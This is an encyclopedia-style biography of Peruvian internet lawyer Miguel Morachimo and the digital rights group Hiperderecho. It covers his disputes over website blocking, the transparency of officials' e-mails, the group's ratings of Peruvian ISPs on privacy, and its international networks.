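# Miguel Morachimo, Peruvian Lawyer and Founder of Hiperderecho

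## Legal education, the founding of Hiperderecho and the posts he has held

Miguel Enrique Morachimo Rodríguez is a Peruvian lawyer who specialises in internet law and policy. He has a law degree from the Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú and a Master of Laws (LL.M.) from Stanford Law School. He founded Hiperderecho, a non-profit association in Lima that researches and defends human rights online, and headed it for most of its first decade. Dilmar Villena Fernández Baca, a constitutional law specialist on its staff, became executive director in January 2022.

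### Digital rights and the work of Hiperderecho

Digital rights are familiar human rights, such as free expression, privacy and access to information, applied to the internet and other digital technology. Few of them need new legal text. Peru's constitution forbids anyone to open or intercept private communications without a judge's reasoned order. It also gives people a right to information held by the state, with exceptions for personal privacy, national security and whatever a statute expressly excludes. Digital rights work means applying such clauses to things their drafters did not have in mind. Lawyers have to establish, for example, whether the first clause protects messages in a chat app or whether the second covers a minister's e-mail. *Correos electrónicos y mensajes de funcionarios públicos como información pública* (Morachimo Rodríguez and Villena Fernández Baca, 2021), a law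 journal article, addresses the e-mail question, which Morachimo also took to court.

Hiperderecho's simpler version for lay readers is *10 Derechos Digitales* (2017), an activity book for children and adults. Its narrator, a spectacled bear called Hiperión, tells readers that they use technology as citizens as well as consumers, and that Peruvian law already contains their rights, although few people know it.

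When Hiperderecho (*derecho* means both "law" and "right") began work, Peru had little settled internet policy. According to the short history in Hiperderecho's *La Voz de la Internet Peruana* (2017), private companies ran the Peruvian internet almost alone in its first years. In 2003 the state set up a commission on the information society and an office for electronic government. A national digital plan followed in 2005 and a second version in 2011, but in 2017 Hiperderecho could find no official information on the second plan's progress. More than 40 per cent of Peruvians were using the internet regularly in 2015, according to the national statistics institute, so it no longer concerned only a minority of engineers and businesses.

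That report is also a fair example of the group's research. From 22 December 2016 to 31 March 2017, Hiperderecho ran an online public consultation with a single question, which reforms Peru's digital ecosystem needed. It asked people to answer as if they were speaking to a member of Congress or a minister, and they could propose a reform or vote for someone else's. More than 500 people took part. Staff merged duplicates and removed off-topic proposals, which cut 41 proposals to 27 and 2,066 votes to 1,987, and then researched Peruvian law and policy on each theme. Doing official paperwork online received 464 votes, getting public bodies' systems to work together received 265, and more resources for the police unit that fights online fraud received 101.

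Several of the proposals were already law. One, with 29 votes, was for immediate access to security-camera footage after reports of physical or sexual violence, without waiting for a prosecutor's order. A legislative decree of September 2015 already required that police and prosecutors be given access wherever there was reason to presume a crime, but the government had not issued the regulation needed to put this into practice. Hiperderecho concluded that many citizens did not know the existing law and that Peru lacked basic figures, on computer crime for example, that lawmakers would need before changing it. It did not present the voters as a representative sample. They had chosen to take part, and Hiperderecho had publicised the consultation on social media and with printed material in Lima, so the votes reflect the views of engaged internet users more than those of Peruvians at large.

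Hiperderecho also teaches, and much of this work is about the online harassment of women and girls. CLADEM's *Hiperderecho*, a profile prepared with the backing of the United Nations Population Fund, cites as background figures from Peru's women's ministry, which show 1,012 cases of online harassment and violence in 2019, with women as the victims in 88 per cent of them. After a 2018 legislative decree on the subject, Hiperderecho set out to publicise that digital sexual harassment is a crime victims can report. It held workshops in several regions to teach adolescents and teachers how to recognise, prevent and report such abuse. It also built Tecnoresistencias, a website with legal, technical and social advice for people who face it. The profile's results are all activities (workshops held, young leaders introduced to officials), and it gives no figures on whether harassment fell or more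 victims went to the police. Rodríguez Ojeda's *Informe de prácticas profesionales en la ONG Hiperderecho* (2023), a degree thesis at Mexico's national university, describes a placement at Hiperderecho, which dealt with teaching materials for workshops of this kind.

In January 2025, Hiperderecho sent its *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Four months later, it sent its *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley N° 10880/2024-CR* (2025), about a bill to protect children and adolescents online, to the congressional committee on women and the family. Morachimo was no longer director when Hiperderecho sent these comments, but his own work had included comments to Congress from early on.

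Outside funders pay for at least some of this work. Internews, an American non-profit that supports independent media, funded the 2017 consultation. Google supported Hiperderecho's *internet somos todxs 2019* (2020), a publication about threats to the internet and about people whose creative or professional projects would be impossible without it. Google has a commercial interest in some of the subjects on which Hiperderecho takes positions, including copyright and privacy, so its support is relevant when the two agree.

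Hiperderecho's description of its purpose has changed over the years. Open AIR's *Miguel Morachimo*, a speaker biography for a 2013 conference, gives the aim as improving public understanding of law and technology. By 2017 the group had added respect for rights and freedoms in digital environments, and listed its subjects as free expression, copyright, privacy and computer crime. Morachimo went further in Global Network Initiative's *Hiperderecho Joins GNI’s Civil Society Constituency* (2021), describing research under "a human rights and social justice framework" and an internet that would be safe for disadvantaged and at-risk groups in particular. The change is probably one of emphasis, since these are short texts for different audiences and the 2021 statement still includes public understanding, but it fits the growth of the group's work on gender violence.

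### Law degrees in Lima and California

Law graduates in Peru commonly qualify in two steps, earning a bachelor's degree and then the professional title of *abogado*, or lawyer. Villena Fernández Baca's published CV dates his bachelor's degree to 2017 and his thesis for the title to 2020, both at PUCP. The article bearing both men's names lists Villena as a bachelor of law and Morachimo as *abogado*, so Morachimo holds the full professional title, also from PUCP.

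He had his PUCP degree by 2013, when it was the only degree listed in his Open AIR biography. MyData's *Miguel Morachimo*, a biography for a conference session on 11 December 2020, lists the PUCP degree and an LL.M. in Law, Science, and Technology from Stanford. Neither biography gives a year for either degree. He probably went to Stanford between the two conferences, when he was already an established lawyer running an organisation. A short biography can leave out a degree, but a Stanford master's in exactly the subject of the conference would be an odd omission.

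The journal article might narrow the date of Morachimo's Stanford master's a little. Morachimo Rodríguez and Villena Fernández Baca submitted the article to *Advocatus*, a review that law students at the Universidad de Lima edit, and the editorial committee received it on 17 November 2019. Morachimo's credit line includes the master's, so if that line was in the manuscript, he had the degree by late 2019. But the issue came out in 2021, and authors often update their credits in proof, so December 2020 remains the safer limit.

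Little information is available about Morachimo's career before Hiperderecho beyond his 2013 biography. According to Open AIR, by that year he had written several times for national newspapers, magazines and online media, and had appeared on national television and radio. He specialised in technology, media, the internet and free-speech policy. The biography mentions no law firm or earlier employer. Hiperderecho already existed by then, so he may have done some or all of the press work during his first months as its director.

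### From founder to former director

Hiperderecho dates from 2012. It gave that year for its founding in the 2017 report, and CLADEM also says the group's work began then. Writing to Congress on 20 May 2025, Hiperderecho claimed more than 12 years of experience, which puts the start before May 2013. None of the three texts gives separate dates for the start of work and the association's entry in the public register, which can be months apart for a small non-profit.

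The evidence that Morachimo founded Hiperderecho is weaker than the evidence for its founding year. MyData introduced him in 2020 as "Founder and Executive Director" and mentioned no co-founder. Conferences usually print what a speaker sends them, so this is most likely his own description. Hiperderecho's 2017 account of itself gives the founding year but names no founders. Nothing in these documents contradicts him, though, and he was already speaking abroad as the group's director a year after it began. Others may also have signed the founding papers, since the word "founder" does not rule that out.

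Open AIR called him director in 2013, and so did Necessary and Proportionate's *Miguel Morachimo*, an undated author biography on the website of a campaign against excessive state surveillance. In December 2020 he was executive director, the title that the Global Network Initiative, an international body of companies and civil society groups, also used on 15 May 2021. The Initiative's text is stronger evidence than a speaker biography because it is an outside organisation's announcement of a new member and quotes that member's representative. The change from "director" to "executive director" may not have been a promotion, since both titles describe the head of a small organisation and the shorter one may only be looser English.

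The documents give Morachimo's title only on particular dates, so they don't show that he ran Hiperderecho every month from 2013 to 2021. He probably took his Stanford LL.M., which takes an academic year in California, during that period, and someone in Lima may have stood in for him while he was away.

The information on the handover comes from Morachimo's successor, Villena Fernández Baca, who joined Hiperderecho as a legal and policy analyst in October 2019, became legal director in January 2021 and has been executive director since January 2022. The first job included supporting the group's court cases, and the second included planning them. *Advocatus* received their joint article within weeks of Villena's arrival, so the two worked together from the start. Villena had led the organisation's legal strategy for a year before taking over, so the handover looks like an ordinary internal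 succession.

Villena's CV also describes the post as leading the organization, supervising its legal, research and technology areas, making the main decisions, and representing the group publicly. Morachimo's job was probably less divided in 2013, when Hiperderecho was a year old. The CV does not mention him or give a reason for the change. He must have left the post between mid-May 2021, when he was still speaking as executive director, and January 2022, and the end of 2021 is the obvious guess. He may have kept another tie to the association after that.

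### Lectures, advice to Congress and peer review

Morachimo's academic work has mostly been occasional. In 2013, Open AIR described him as "a frequent guest lecturer in universities", without naming the universities or the subjects. This description is not evidence that he taught a course of his own.

The same biography credits him with many consultations in Congress, again without listing them. In Peru, the committees that examine bills hear from outside specialists in person or in writing. In its 2025 letter on children's safety online, for example, Hiperderecho introduced itself and its expertise to the committee's chair and commented on the bill. Giving such advice confers no office or vote, but it offers a group like Hiperderecho a chance to change the text before it becomes law.

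He has also written for specialists outside Peru. WILMap, a Stanford database of laws on when internet companies are liable for what their users do, includes his article on Peru's first attempts to regulate the liability of internet service providers. The entry lists his affiliation as Hiperderecho.

The only academic role that an institution itself confirms for Morachimo is a modest one from after the handover. He was one of ten reviewers for issue 57 of *Ius et Praxis* (2023), the official journal of Universidad de Lima's law faculty. The list of reviewers, published in December 2023, gives the abbreviation for a master's degree before his name and PUCP after it. The editors devoted the issue mainly to artificial intelligence, though its articles also cover advertising in virtual worlds, digital tokens in the fashion industry, the digitisation of Peru's courts and the constitutionality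 of Peruvian law on fake news. The list does not show who reviewed which article, information that journals normally keep confidential.

Two years after Villena took over, the journal listed Morachimo under his old university, PUCP, rather than Hiperderecho. He may have been teaching at PUCP by then, or the editors may have put down where he qualified. Universidad de Lima printed only an institution beside each reviewer's name, with no post, department or course, so the entry doesn't prove that he worked at PUCP.

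## His legal work and arguments in Peru

Most of Morachimo's documented legal disputes in Peru depend on the ranking of legal norms. Statutes rank below the constitution, and executive decrees and regulations rank below statutes. He argued that the government cannot restrict free expression or access to information by decree alone, and that a judge should decide disputed cases. His earliest case, from 2013, was harder for him because the statute itself was the problem.

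### The Pirate Bay's Peruvian address and the cybercrime law

In early December 2013, the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay made thepiratebay.pe its main address. Six days later, the copyright commission of Indecopi, Peru's competition and intellectual property agency, ordered the Peruvian registrar to cancel the domain name. Morachimo (2014), in *[2013 Assessment] Cybercrime in Peru*, called this perhaps the case that best showed the fragility of the Peruvian system.

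According to Morachimo, the commission acted without a request and relied on other countries' prosecutions of the site's administrators for contributing to copyright infringement. It did not hear the people affected or notify them of the order, and he knew of no infringement case that followed. He thought the worst part was that the commission had acted legally, because the Copyright Act let an administrative agency suspend any website it believed was infringing copyright, even with no proceedings under way.

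Indecopi may issue precautionary orders to stop plausibly illegal harm from becoming irreparable, as Espinoza Chavez, Blas Ochochoque and Gomez Perez (2022) explain in *Declaración de calidad regulatoria respecto a la modificación del Reglamento de Neutralidad*, a report for the telecoms regulator OSIPTEL. Such an order can be justified for a film because copies can spread widely before a full hearing ends, and prosecutions abroad are some evidence of illegality. But a precautionary order only makes sense as a temporary measure before a decision. If no case followed, the commission had in practice given a final ruling without hearing the other side.

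The same short text lists the cybercrime law among the disputes of 2013, next to trade negotiations and proposals to filter pornography, but Morachimo did not argue for or against the law there. In 2020, while he was director, Hiperderecho defended the law's wording against a bill to replace it, in a letter to the congressional justice committee titled *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley N 05630/2020-CR*. Under the existing text (Law 30096, as amended by Law 30171), illegal access meant deliberately and illegitimately entering a computer system by breaching its security measures, punishable by one to four years in prison. The bill would have raised the penalty to three to six years and removed the requirement to breach security measures. Hiperderecho also objected that the bill did not require deliberate conduct. This objection was only partly fair, since the bill did require an intention to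 obtain information or some other criminal intention.

Morachimo was director of Hiperderecho during the 2017 consultation. Afterward, the organization warned against raising these penalties without figures on reported cases, prosecutions and sentences.

### The decree against motorcycle taxis

On 14 November 2019 the Peruvian government issued a decree to stop people from offering taxi rides on motorcycles through apps and websites. The transport ministry said the service was illegal and put people's safety and lives at risk. The decree applied to motorcycles and similar light vehicles, not to cars.

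The ministry's transport policy office would report an offending app or site to its communications programmes office, which then ordered internet service providers (ISPs) to block it by a deadline it set. Another office had up to 30 working days to check that the ISPs had obeyed. *Digging Deep into Silent Internet Censorship in Peru* (Morachimo, 2020) gave the deadline as less than 24 hours. The blocking clauses contain no such figure for ISPs, but they provide for the communications programmes office to request a block from the day after it receives a report, which may be the source of Morachimo's figure.

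The ministry moved quickly. On 20 November the newspaper *El Comercio* reported that four ISPs had blocked more than 32 IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, to disable Picap, a Colombian motorcycle-taxi app. The ministry also wrote to Google and Apple asking them to block apps of this kind. Through an information request, Hiperderecho's lawyers learned that in the first days the ministry had asked for blocks on 18 sites, including apps, websites and Facebook pages, some of them groups where motorcycle owners advertised rides. As Hiperderecho told Congress the following year, an ISP can't block a single Facebook page without blocking the whole domain, because connections to Facebook are encrypted.

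Whether the orders were lawful depended on Peru's network neutrality rules. A 2012 statute prohibits ISPs from arbitrarily blocking an application and leaves OSIPTEL to determine which practices are not arbitrary. OSIPTEL's 2016 regulation allowed ISPs to block in an emergency, on a judge's order, or where the regulation authorised the measure. The authorised measures included blocking "con motivo de una norma específica" (by reason of a specific norm). The ministry relied on those words because, in its view, the decree was a specific norm and ISPs could therefore follow it without a judge's order.

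On 10 December 2019 Morachimo signed Hiperderecho's *Denuncia actos contrarios al Reglamento de Neutralidad de Red*, a complaint to OSIPTEL against Telefónica, Claro, Entel and Bitel. He objected that the ministry was citing its own decree as the source of its power. He read the exception as covering only norms with the rank of a statute, and only material that a person without legal training could easily recognise as illegal, such as child sexual abuse images or the sale of controlled substances. Otherwise, he argued, officials could treat defamation, leaks of personal data or unfair competition the same way. He asked why the rules mentioned court orders at all, since anything a judge would block is also contrary to some legal norm.

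His point about rank was strong, because a ministry that can authorise itself has hardly any limit on its power. The requirement of obvious illegality was his own proposal and does not appear in the regulation. He also overstated the judge's role in 2020, when he told foreign readers that only a judge could order a block, apart from one "carve out". The regulation provided several routes to a block, including a court order.

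Morachimo also made a weaker argument in the complaint, accusing the companies of breaking a ban on blocking lawful applications. That ban covers blocking on an operator's own initiative, but these operators were following orders. One paragraph of the complaint discusses whether the service infringed copyright, and is probably left over from an earlier filing.

Morachimo accepted that a state may block a site in exceptional circumstances, after an independent authority has weighed the case. The complaint quotes a 2011 declaration in which four international experts on free expression compared the mandatory blocking of entire websites to banning a newspaper or broadcaster. The comparison fits Picap rather poorly, since people used it mainly to get a ride, but it is a better fit for the Facebook groups and for other sites a ministry might block later. His procedural criticism applies in either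 case, because the ministry published no list of what it had blocked, gave the businesses no warning and offered them no appeal.

Morachimo acknowledged that government blocking had surprising public support. He found this understandable because many Peruvians, especially women and "gender dissidents", faced hate and violence online every day. But he argued that the need to prevent harm did not justify what he called authoritarian solutions.

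The complaint seems to have led to no penalty. Espinoza Chavez and colleagues review the neutrality cases from 2017 to the end of 2022 and report a fine on Claro for blocking ports (the numbered channels that internet services use) but none over Picap.

### The lawsuits and the new blocking rule

Hiperderecho also went to court, though sources disagree on when. Morachimo wrote in July 2020 that it had filed a constitutional claim less than a month after the decree. According to the regulator's report, Hiperderecho brought two suits on 27 October 2020, one against the decree's blocking clauses and one against the "specific norm" exception in the neutrality regulation. Both were *acciones populares*, a procedure for asking the courts to strike down a regulation or decree that conflicts with the constitution or a statute. Either Hiperderecho had filed an earlier claim, perhaps one that failed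 on a formality, or the regulator's date marks a later step in the same litigation. The report, written 26 months later, mentions no judgment, and no later ruling has been found.

The rule changed anyway. In July 2022 OSIPTEL published a draft that replaced "specific norm" with "norm with the rank of law". Its staff cited decisions of the Constitutional Tribunal, Peru's highest court on constitutional questions, to argue that only norms of that rank may restrict fundamental rights. Morachimo had asked OSIPTEL to read the rule this way in 2019. The staff did not credit Hiperderecho with the idea, but they listed its two suits in the background to the reform and avoiding further legal challenges among the benefits, so the litigation probably had some influence, whatever its outcome in court.

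Indecopi then objected that the new wording might endanger its own blocking orders, and OSIPTEL added another exception. *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley 7483/2023-CR* (Blas Ochochoque and Espinoza Chavez, 2024) quotes the text in force in April 2024, which allowed ISPs to block a service to comply with a norm with the rank of law, a contract with the state, or an administrative act by a competent authority exercising its functions.

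This was at best a partial success for Morachimo's position. The ministry could no longer present its decree as a sufficient norm, but an order to block one named app looks very much like an administrative act. A court would then have to decide whether the ministry had the authority to give that order, which again raises the question of whether the decree is valid.

His own test also had a gap. In the complaint, he warned that district authorities might start ordering blocks under rules they had written themselves. His test required such rules to have the rank of law, but municipal ordinances already have that rank in Peru. Only his further condition, that the illegality be obvious, would have stopped these blocks.

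A bill of April 2024 would have written much the same blocking procedure into statute for taxi apps that failed to meet the bill's requirements. The regulator's staff considered such a measure valid if it was necessary and proportionate, and asked for a fuller justification. The bill would have answered the objection that the procedure lacked the rank of a statute, but it would still have allowed blocking without a judge's involvement.

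### Error404, a list of blocked sites

Hiperderecho compiled its own list because the ministry had not published one. Morachimo announced the plan in July 2020, with the support of an international fellowship, and the database, Error404, was online by December. Guerrero (2020) explains in *Error 404* that Hiperderecho drew on answers to information requests, news reports, official press releases, and the ISPs' own reports about network neutrality. It found 26 web addresses that ISPs had blocked at some point under the powers of Indecopi or the transport ministry.

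The motorcycle decree accounted for only a small part of the blocking. Most of the addresses belonged to football and music streaming sites, and Indecopi had ordered most of the blocks at the request of companies that complained of copyright infringement. In August 2018, for example, at Fox Latin American Channel's request, Indecopi ordered Telefónica and Claro to block Roja Directa, a site that streamed football matches without the rights. Most of the blocks dated from 2018 and 2019, and by late 2020 the ISPs had lifted them or the sites had disappeared.

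Guerrero called the list representative but not comprehensive. It is hard to test whether it is representative, because it depends on what public bodies and companies chose to disclose. If more than half of the 26 addresses were for football and music, at most 12 were for anything else, so the list must leave out some of the 18 sites that the ministry named in its first days. Some of the ministry's requests, such as those for Facebook pages, may never have led to a block.

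Guerrero conceded that many readers would favour blocking pirated football or unregulated motorcycle taxis. He objected to the method, which he thought the transport ministry had copied from Indecopi and other ministries might copy next. He also thought that Indecopi had interpreted its powers "creatively". In the case of thepiratebay.pe, Morachimo had instead accepted that the Copyright Act gave Indecopi the power, and he criticised the Act. OSIPTEL's staff also accept that Indecopi has the power, because copyright law allows it to order an unlawful activity to stop immediately. But a power to stop an infringer may not extend to giving orders to ISPs. Morachimo's criticism is safer than Guerrero's because it holds even if Indecopi has read the law correctly.

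The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Error 404*, last modified in March 2026, lists the project as active, but Hiperderecho may no longer be adding new blocks to it.

### Officials' e-mails and messages

Morachimo's *Advocatus* article with Villena is about another restriction imposed by decree. Peru's transparency law presumes that all information held by the state is public. In September 2017 the government added Article 16-A to the law's regulations, barring public access to everything in officials' e-mails and messaging apps. In November 2018 it replaced this ban with a milder rule on e-mail. The public could now obtain "institutional information of a public nature" from an official's e-mails, but the official who used the account had to supply it.

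Morachimo Rodríguez and Villena Fernández Baca considered both versions unconstitutional. Under the transparency law, information is public if a state body created it, obtained it or holds it, whatever the medium. They argued that this covers official e-mail accounts, as well as messaging apps on a phone when the state pays for the phone or its data. The law has exceptions for secret, reserved and confidential information, but these depend on what a document contains, and only a norm with the rank of law can add to them. They therefore considered the 2017 ban invalid. They also rejected the 2018 rule because it invented a category of "institutional" information and let officials decide about their own mail, whereas the law makes an officer designated by each public body responsible for releasing information.

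The privacy objection is serious. The Constitutional Tribunal has held that workers keep the right to secret communications even on systems their employer owns. The government's transparency directorate applied this to official accounts in its opinion on the 2017 rule. It agreed that the accounts could contain public information but prohibited release without the official's written consent.

Morachimo and Villena replied that the right protects private communications, and that the Tribunal itself had excluded documents subject to the principle of transparency. They added that people who take public office choose to accept closer scrutiny. They did not deny that an official's mailbox might contain private or sensitive material. In that case, they wrote, the public body should refuse the request and give its reasons, and a judge should decide whether an exception applied.

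In a 2018 press release, *Correos electrónicos institucionales de funcionarios y funcionarias estatales son de acceso público*, the ombudsman's office (Defensoría del Pueblo) also rejected the consent requirement and objected to making disclosure depend on each body's technical capacity.

The case against requiring an official's consent is convincing, since an official with something to hide has every reason to withhold it. The article's wider test is harder to apply. A public body "holds" a message to an official's spouse on its server just as it holds a procurement order, so disclosure depends almost entirely on the privacy exception. Somebody has to sort the messages before a case reaches a judge, and there is little in the article about how to do that without reading them all. The fact that the state pays for an official phone also doesn't settle what happens when a minister conducts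 state business on a personal one.

Morachimo disclosed in a note to the article that he was a plaintiff in an *acción popular* against article 16-A.

### The alleged leak at the identity registry

On 19 June 2018 Morachimo published an article on Hiperderecho's website about RENIEC, the state registry that keeps Peruvians' identity records. Its title translates as "RENIEC denied that there had been a leak of personal data. We confirmed it". Hiperderecho cited the article in the 2020 letter to Congress as one of several reports its staff had made over three years about security failures in state systems. The letter gives no details of the data involved or how Morachimo confirmed the leak, so the citation is evidence that he publicly disagreed with RENIEC but does not settle who was right.

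Hiperderecho opposed a proposal in the cybercrime bill to make international information-security standards compulsory for all public bodies, most of which already had to follow them. It cited the example of RENIEC, which had adopted both standards. In May 2020, the press still reported that hackers had broken into the payment system for a family benefit that RENIEC helped to manage. The reported breach is a good reason not to rely on certificates alone, but it does not show that the standards are useless.

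None of Morachimo's writings and filings described above deals with artificial intelligence or its regulation in Peru.

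## Regional and international networks

Foreign organisations paid for part of Hiperderecho's work and gave Morachimo readers and contacts outside Peru. Some of these connections were his own, made through an article or a conference appearance, for example, and others were Hiperderecho's. The fellowship behind Error404 was partly his and partly Hiperderecho's.

### The GNI-Internews Fellowship

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) ran this fellowship with Internews. Internews announced twelve fellowships over two years for organisations in Latin America, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and the first six began in 2019. Morachimo was one of the six fellows in 2020.

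Opportunity Desk (2019), a website that lists grants and scholarships, published the call for applications. Each organisation would receive $10,000 to $20,000 for a year. Its fellow would take part in four GNI board meetings and networking events, join calls on digital rights policy, help write analysis papers, and meet technology company staff in members-only discussions. The call required fellows to attend three meetings in person, though some of the 2020 meetings probably moved online because of the pandemic. The grant went to the organisation, but the person who would take part had to apply, which explains why GNI listed Morachimo by name in 2020 and wrote a year later that Hiperderecho had participated.

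Each fellow had to produce something useful for advocacy, such as a research report, a policy brief or a database. The Global Network Initiative's *How GNI-Internews Fellows Are Putting GNI Participation into Practice* (2020) describes the six projects. Morachimo planned an "online advocacy hub" about the legal loophole that Peru's government was using to block sites and apps. Devdutta Mukhopadhyay's project was the closest to his, since she was collecting data on blocked websites in India and studying how lawyers challenged the blocks. Sandra Aceng studied how internet shutdowns affected women in Uganda, and Miraj Chowdhury documented the removal of journalists' social media accounts in Bangladesh. Paloma Lara Castro, of the Paraguayan group TEDIC, worked on surveillance under emergency powers, and Liz Orembo worked on Kenya's taxes on foreign internet companies.

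Applications closed on 10 October 2019, five weeks before the motorcycle decree, so he can't have applied with a project about it. He may have proposed a project on website blocking in general, since Indecopi was already ordering blocks, or settled on the subject after GNI chose him.

In his fellowship post, Morachimo pointed to a proposal for an exception similar to the Peruvian loophole in Mexico's network neutrality rules. The proposal had alarmed R3D, a Mexican digital rights group that was already a GNI member.

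He thanked Internews and GNI for their support. The money probably came from the United States government. Global Network Initiative's *Meet the 2021 GNI Emerging Voices Fellows from Bolivia, Philippines, and Senegal* (2021) names the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Labor, and Human Rights as the funder of the following year's programme and treats the fellowships run with Internews as part of the same effort. This may matter to readers of a campaign against a Peruvian decree, although Error404 drew its evidence from Peruvian sources that they could check. The wider project was ending by June 2023, after five years, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Fellows* (2023).

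### Hiperderecho as a member of GNI

GNI has four constituencies: technology companies, civil society organisations, academics and their institutions, and investors. Through it, a group like Hiperderecho can learn how companies make decisions about free expression and privacy, and can make its case to them without going through a regulator.

In May 2021 the Global Network Initiative announced that Hiperderecho had joined its civil society constituency. Morachimo said that membership would help the group improve digital human rights policy in Peru and benefit from GNI's "multistakeholder perspective". The fellowship was probably the more immediate cause, because it had let both sides try out the relationship for a year, and several other fellows' organisations also became members. GNI's executive director, Judith Lichtenberg, welcomed Hiperderecho's experience in analysing internet legislation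 and its attention to gender. The announcement also described the blocks in Error404 as "illegal", which was Hiperderecho's position, not a court's finding.

Hiperderecho held the membership, and Morachimo took part in board meetings as a fellow, not as a board member. Neither the announcement nor his biographies mention a seat on GNI's board or any other, or a second fellowship. But the latest dated biography is from December 2020, so it would not include later posts.

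### Rating internet providers on privacy

Hiperderecho's longest-running foreign partnership produced *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* (Who Defends Your Data?), a series of reports that rate Peruvian ISPs on how they protect customers' privacy. The reports follow the model of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights non-profit that has rated companies in the United States since 2011. Groups in Latin America began adapting the model in 2015, and EFF's *Quién defiende tus datos en América Latina y España* (2023) counts ten countries with such reports. Hiperderecho published its first edition in November 2015 and others in March 2019 and October 2020. A fourth is labelled 2021.

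The first edition awarded up to one star for each of five practices, as EFF explained at the launch:

- publishing a clear privacy policy that covers what data the company collects, how long it keeps them and how it handles official requests;
- requiring a judge's order before handing over either the content of communications or metadata (records such as who contacted whom, when and from where);
- promising to tell customers about a government request as soon as the law allows;
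- publishing figures on government requests, including who made them and why;
- defending users' privacy publicly, for example before Congress, or challenging surveillance laws.

No company received credit for telling customers about requests or for publishing figures on them. Only Movistar, Telefónica's brand in Peru, received credit for requiring a judge's order, and it got half a star. Claro did not publish its privacy policy on its Peruvian website, though Telmex, part of the same group, published one in Mexico.

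The subject was topical because in July 2015 the government had issued Legislative Decree 1182, which made companies retain metadata and let police obtain a phone's location without a prior judicial order. At first the police could use this power only when a crime was in progress. In 2021 legislators extended it to preliminary investigations of various crimes, including illegal mining.

Morachimo's clearest personal contribution was to the second edition. Guerrero, Borgioli and Morachimo (2019), in *¿Quién defiende tus datos?*, rated six companies: Movistar, Claro, Entel, Bitel, Olo and Inkacel. They used only what the companies published on their websites, because they wanted to know what an ordinary customer could find out. They did not check whether the companies kept their promises. They set the standard above the legal minimum, so a company could obey every law and still score badly.

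Five of the six companies failed. Movistar earned a full star for requiring a judge's order for both content and metadata, while Bitel and Claro got half a star because their commitments covered only content. EFF reported that no company promised to notify customers as soon as possible, and that none earned a star for publicly defending their privacy.

Morachimo was also director when the 2020 edition came out, and probably when the 2015 one did, but he is not credited as a researcher on the 2020 edition. Guerrero Argote (2020) did the research for that edition, *¿Quién defiende tus datos?*, and added criteria for digital security and for publishing the rules that authorities must follow when they ask for data. Movistar and Claro tied for first place.

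The latest edition credits only Morachimo's successor. Villena Fernández Baca (2021), in *¿Quién defiende tus datos?*, rated four companies and added an eighth criterion, on whether they offered websites, contracts or privacy policies in indigenous languages. The stars were as follows, with totals added here:

| Criterion | Movistar | Claro | Bitel | Entel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
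| Judge's order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Notifying customers | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for official requests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Promoting human rights | 1 | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Digital security | 1 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Indigenous languages | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 |
| Total | 7½ | 7⅓ | 2⅔ | 2⅓ |

The gap between the two leaders and the other two companies is large enough that it would remain under most changes to the scoring. Movistar's lead over Claro depends entirely on the language criterion, without which Claro would have won by half a star. Movistar got full marks on that criterion although its Quechua contract was not on its website and Hiperderecho's test call did not reach a Quechua-speaking agent. The company explained that it kept a list of Quechua and Aymara customers and routed their calls accordingly. Accepting this explanation was generous, since the report was supposed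 to measure what any customer could find.

The standard for notification also became easier to meet. In 2020, Movistar and Claro had told Hiperderecho that notifying people under surveillance was illegal and, in practice, impossible. Guerrero Argote thought the legal argument was debatable but took the practical one seriously. In the 2021 edition, a company could earn half a star by publicly explaining why it did not notify its customers, which is how Movistar earned its half star. Claro received the full star even though it promised notification only in labour, civil and family cases, and not in criminal cases, where surveillance is most intrusive.

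Even so, there was progress between 2015 and 2021. Two companies began publishing figures on government requests, which none had done before, and in 2021 Claro refused two demands from the tax agency for its complete customer list. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the reports. Guerrero and colleagues attributed the improvement up to 2019 mainly to Peruvian legislation, and also to stricter standards that multinational companies had to meet elsewhere. From 2019 Hiperderecho also sent the companies drafts for comment. The two that replied in 2020 scored best, and their replies corrected or completed the information, so some of the difference in scores may come from willingness to reply.

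EFF funded the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions and announced the results in English, which brought the ratings to foreign readers. Because these announcements are a partner's summaries, they do not independently confirm the scores.

There seems to have been no Peruvian edition since the one labelled 2021, which EFF lists as the last. Its title page is dated December 2021, but it links to a file that Hiperderecho uploaded in March 2022, so it probably came out after Morachimo had left the director's post. The series has continued elsewhere, including in Paraguay, where TEDIC published *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* (2026) as part of what it describes as an annual evaluation. Hiperderecho had also planned to publish every year, but more than three years passed between its first and second editions.

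### The Al Sur coalition

Al Sur is a consortium of Latin American civil society and academic organisations that work on human rights online. According to *AlSur consortium* (2020), a notice by ADC, an Argentine member, the consortium has eleven members, which aim to share expertise, assess policies with regional effects and take common positions in international debates.

Hiperderecho was working with the Al Sur coalition by 2019, while Morachimo was director. It joined eight other organisations in a submission to David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, for his report on the surveillance industry. TEDIC's *Adquisición y abuso de tecnologías de vigilancia en América Latina* presents the submission as Al Sur's, so Hiperderecho was very likely a member by then, though the text calls it a collaborator and does not give the date it joined.

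The submission argued that governments in the region were buying surveillance technology in secret and without adequate legal limits. Its strongest examples came from outside Peru, including the use of Pegasus spyware against journalists and human rights defenders in Mexico. It listed Peru among the countries that had negotiated with Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The credits name only organisations, so it is unclear whether Morachimo wrote any of it.

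In 2020 the Al Sur coalition issued a statement on the use of personal data in pandemic apps and started an observatory of surveillance practices. IGF's *How applicable are Human Rights Standards in the Context of COVID-19* (2020) describes both. It is the programme for a session that the coalition held that November at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. The coalition wanted governments to show that emergency measures were necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

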